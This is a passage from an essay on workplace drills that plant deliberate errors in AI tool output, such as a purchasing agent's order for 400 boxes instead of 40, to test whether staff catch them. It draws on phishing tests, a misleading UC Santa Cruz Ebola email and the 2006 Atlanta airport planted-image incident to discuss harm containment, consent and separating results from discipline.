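The control group received the fake emails too, so the trial measured the effect of the lesson and of learning that one had failed. It therefore doesn't show that practice on planted errors is useless. It also had no group that got lessons whether or not they clicked, so it cannot isolate the effect of teaching only after a mistake. For AI drills, the trial suggests that a short message after a missed error will achieve little on its own. A company should also debrief people who caught the error, because they may have been lucky.

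Supervising an AI differs from avoiding scams because an employee can usually ignore a suspicious email without much consequence, while a buyer who ignores the purchasing agent has to do its work by hand. Planted AI errors also come from a tool the employer has told staff to use, rather than from an imitation of an outside criminal. Staff who discover the planting may trust the tool and the employer less.

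### What a defensible drill would need

Suppose the company plants the order for 400 boxes of filters in its live purchasing system. The drill must do no harm if the buyer misses the error, including harm from believing it. In August 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent staff a fake phishing email about an Ebola case on campus, which could frighten people even if they clicked on nothing. The university had to assure everyone that there were no cases (*Phishing email with misleading health information*, 2024). Lookout Santa Cruz reported that the university's head of information security apologised for causing "unnecessary panic" and potentially undermining trust in public health messages. So a company could plant a wrong pack size but should not plant a false safety recall.

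When the buyer clicks "approve", software must hold the order automatically, because a supervisor might not notice in time. It must also block every other way the order could affect real work, such as a warehouse worker seeing it and clearing space for 400 boxes. Software can stop the doctor in Hunter and colleagues' example from sending the faulty email, but the doctor could still repeat its advice to the next patient in person. Live drills therefore suit decisions that pass through a single approval step much better than advice that people can act on elsewhere.

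The buyer must also learn about the planted error immediately, whether they approve or reject the order. An incident at Atlanta's airport in April 2006 shows why. According to Schneier (2006), in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*, the words "This is a test" normally appear on the screen shortly after a planted image. This time a software fault kept them from appearing. According to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*, a screener saw what looked like an explosive and pressed the button that should have identified a test. Nothing happened, so she told her supervisor.

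Staff searched the bags by hand and found nothing that matched the image. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, which affected at least 120 flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A ‘Suspicious Image’ Disrupts Atlanta Airport*. The screener did her job correctly. The airport lacked a second way to find out whether the threat was artificial, independent of the software that had planted it.

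A record must identify the planted order so that the system can delete every copy of it, including any in the agent's saved notes, and replace it with the correct order for 40 boxes.

Finally, the company should keep the results separate from discipline. UC San Diego Health told employees that their phishing test results would not affect their employment. Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted images. Even these scores are often too imprecise for that purpose. Decisions about individuals call for a reliability of at least 0.8, and in the last six months of the airport study, about 82% of screeners had seen too few planted images to reach it. Penalties also give staff a reason to hide mistakes or switch to AI tools that the employer can't monitor. Hunter and colleagues raise this risk about drills in general.

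The hard case is a doctor who repeatedly misses planted errors. A hospital can't ignore that, because patients may be at risk. It could offer the doctor more training and then test them in a separate setting, on enough cases to judge fairly, before deciding anything about their job.

### Telling staff in advance

A drill works only if the buyer doesn't know which order is wrong, but the company can still tell buyers beforehand that it will sometimes plant errors and ask them to agree. The main objection is that buyers who expect drills may check more carefully than usual, so the company might not see their normal behaviour.

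Telling people that errors will be planted may reduce surprise only modestly. Employees at UC San Diego Health knew that their employer ran phishing tests, though not when, and more than half still fell for one. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted tumours because they thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic, and planting still made participants more willing to report a tumour. Neither study included people who had not been told, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Losing surprise matters most in a one-off audit, since in a permanent programme the extra care people take when they expect a drill is part of the benefit.

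Employees may not feel free to refuse general consent, and patients who wait longer for a reply because of a drill have not consented at all. The company could let staff representatives help decide which errors are acceptable to plant, and let anyone suspend drills when a delay would matter.

The case for some deception is that it may keep people alert between training sessions. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed phishing tests as a chance to learn and stay vigilant. But those employees had volunteered to be interviewed, and other studies found more stress and fatigue from repeated warnings. ITPro's *They risk damaging confidence* describes how a Canadian health board outraged staff with fake emails offering paid leave, then began reviewing how it designs such exercises. In the UC San Diego results, the email about vacation policy attracted the most clicks, which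 helps explain why testers are tempted to use such bait. The most effective bait is often something that staff care about, which also makes the deception more hurtful.

Staff could also confuse drills with real emergencies. In Atlanta, they mistook a planted threat for a real one. Mistaking a real error for a drill could be worse. A buyer who sees a suspicious order might assume it is another drill and approve it, expecting the system to stop it. Buser and colleagues warn of a related problem at airports, where screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that nothing was planted. Staff therefore need to treat every suspected error as real until the system identifies it as planted, and to investigate if the system reports that it was not.

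The balance depends on the work. Most purchase orders can wait a few minutes while a buyer checks whether an error is real, so occasional drills could be reasonable if the company meets the other conditions. In an emergency department, a delay of a few minutes could harm a patient, so staff should practise on planted errors elsewhere.
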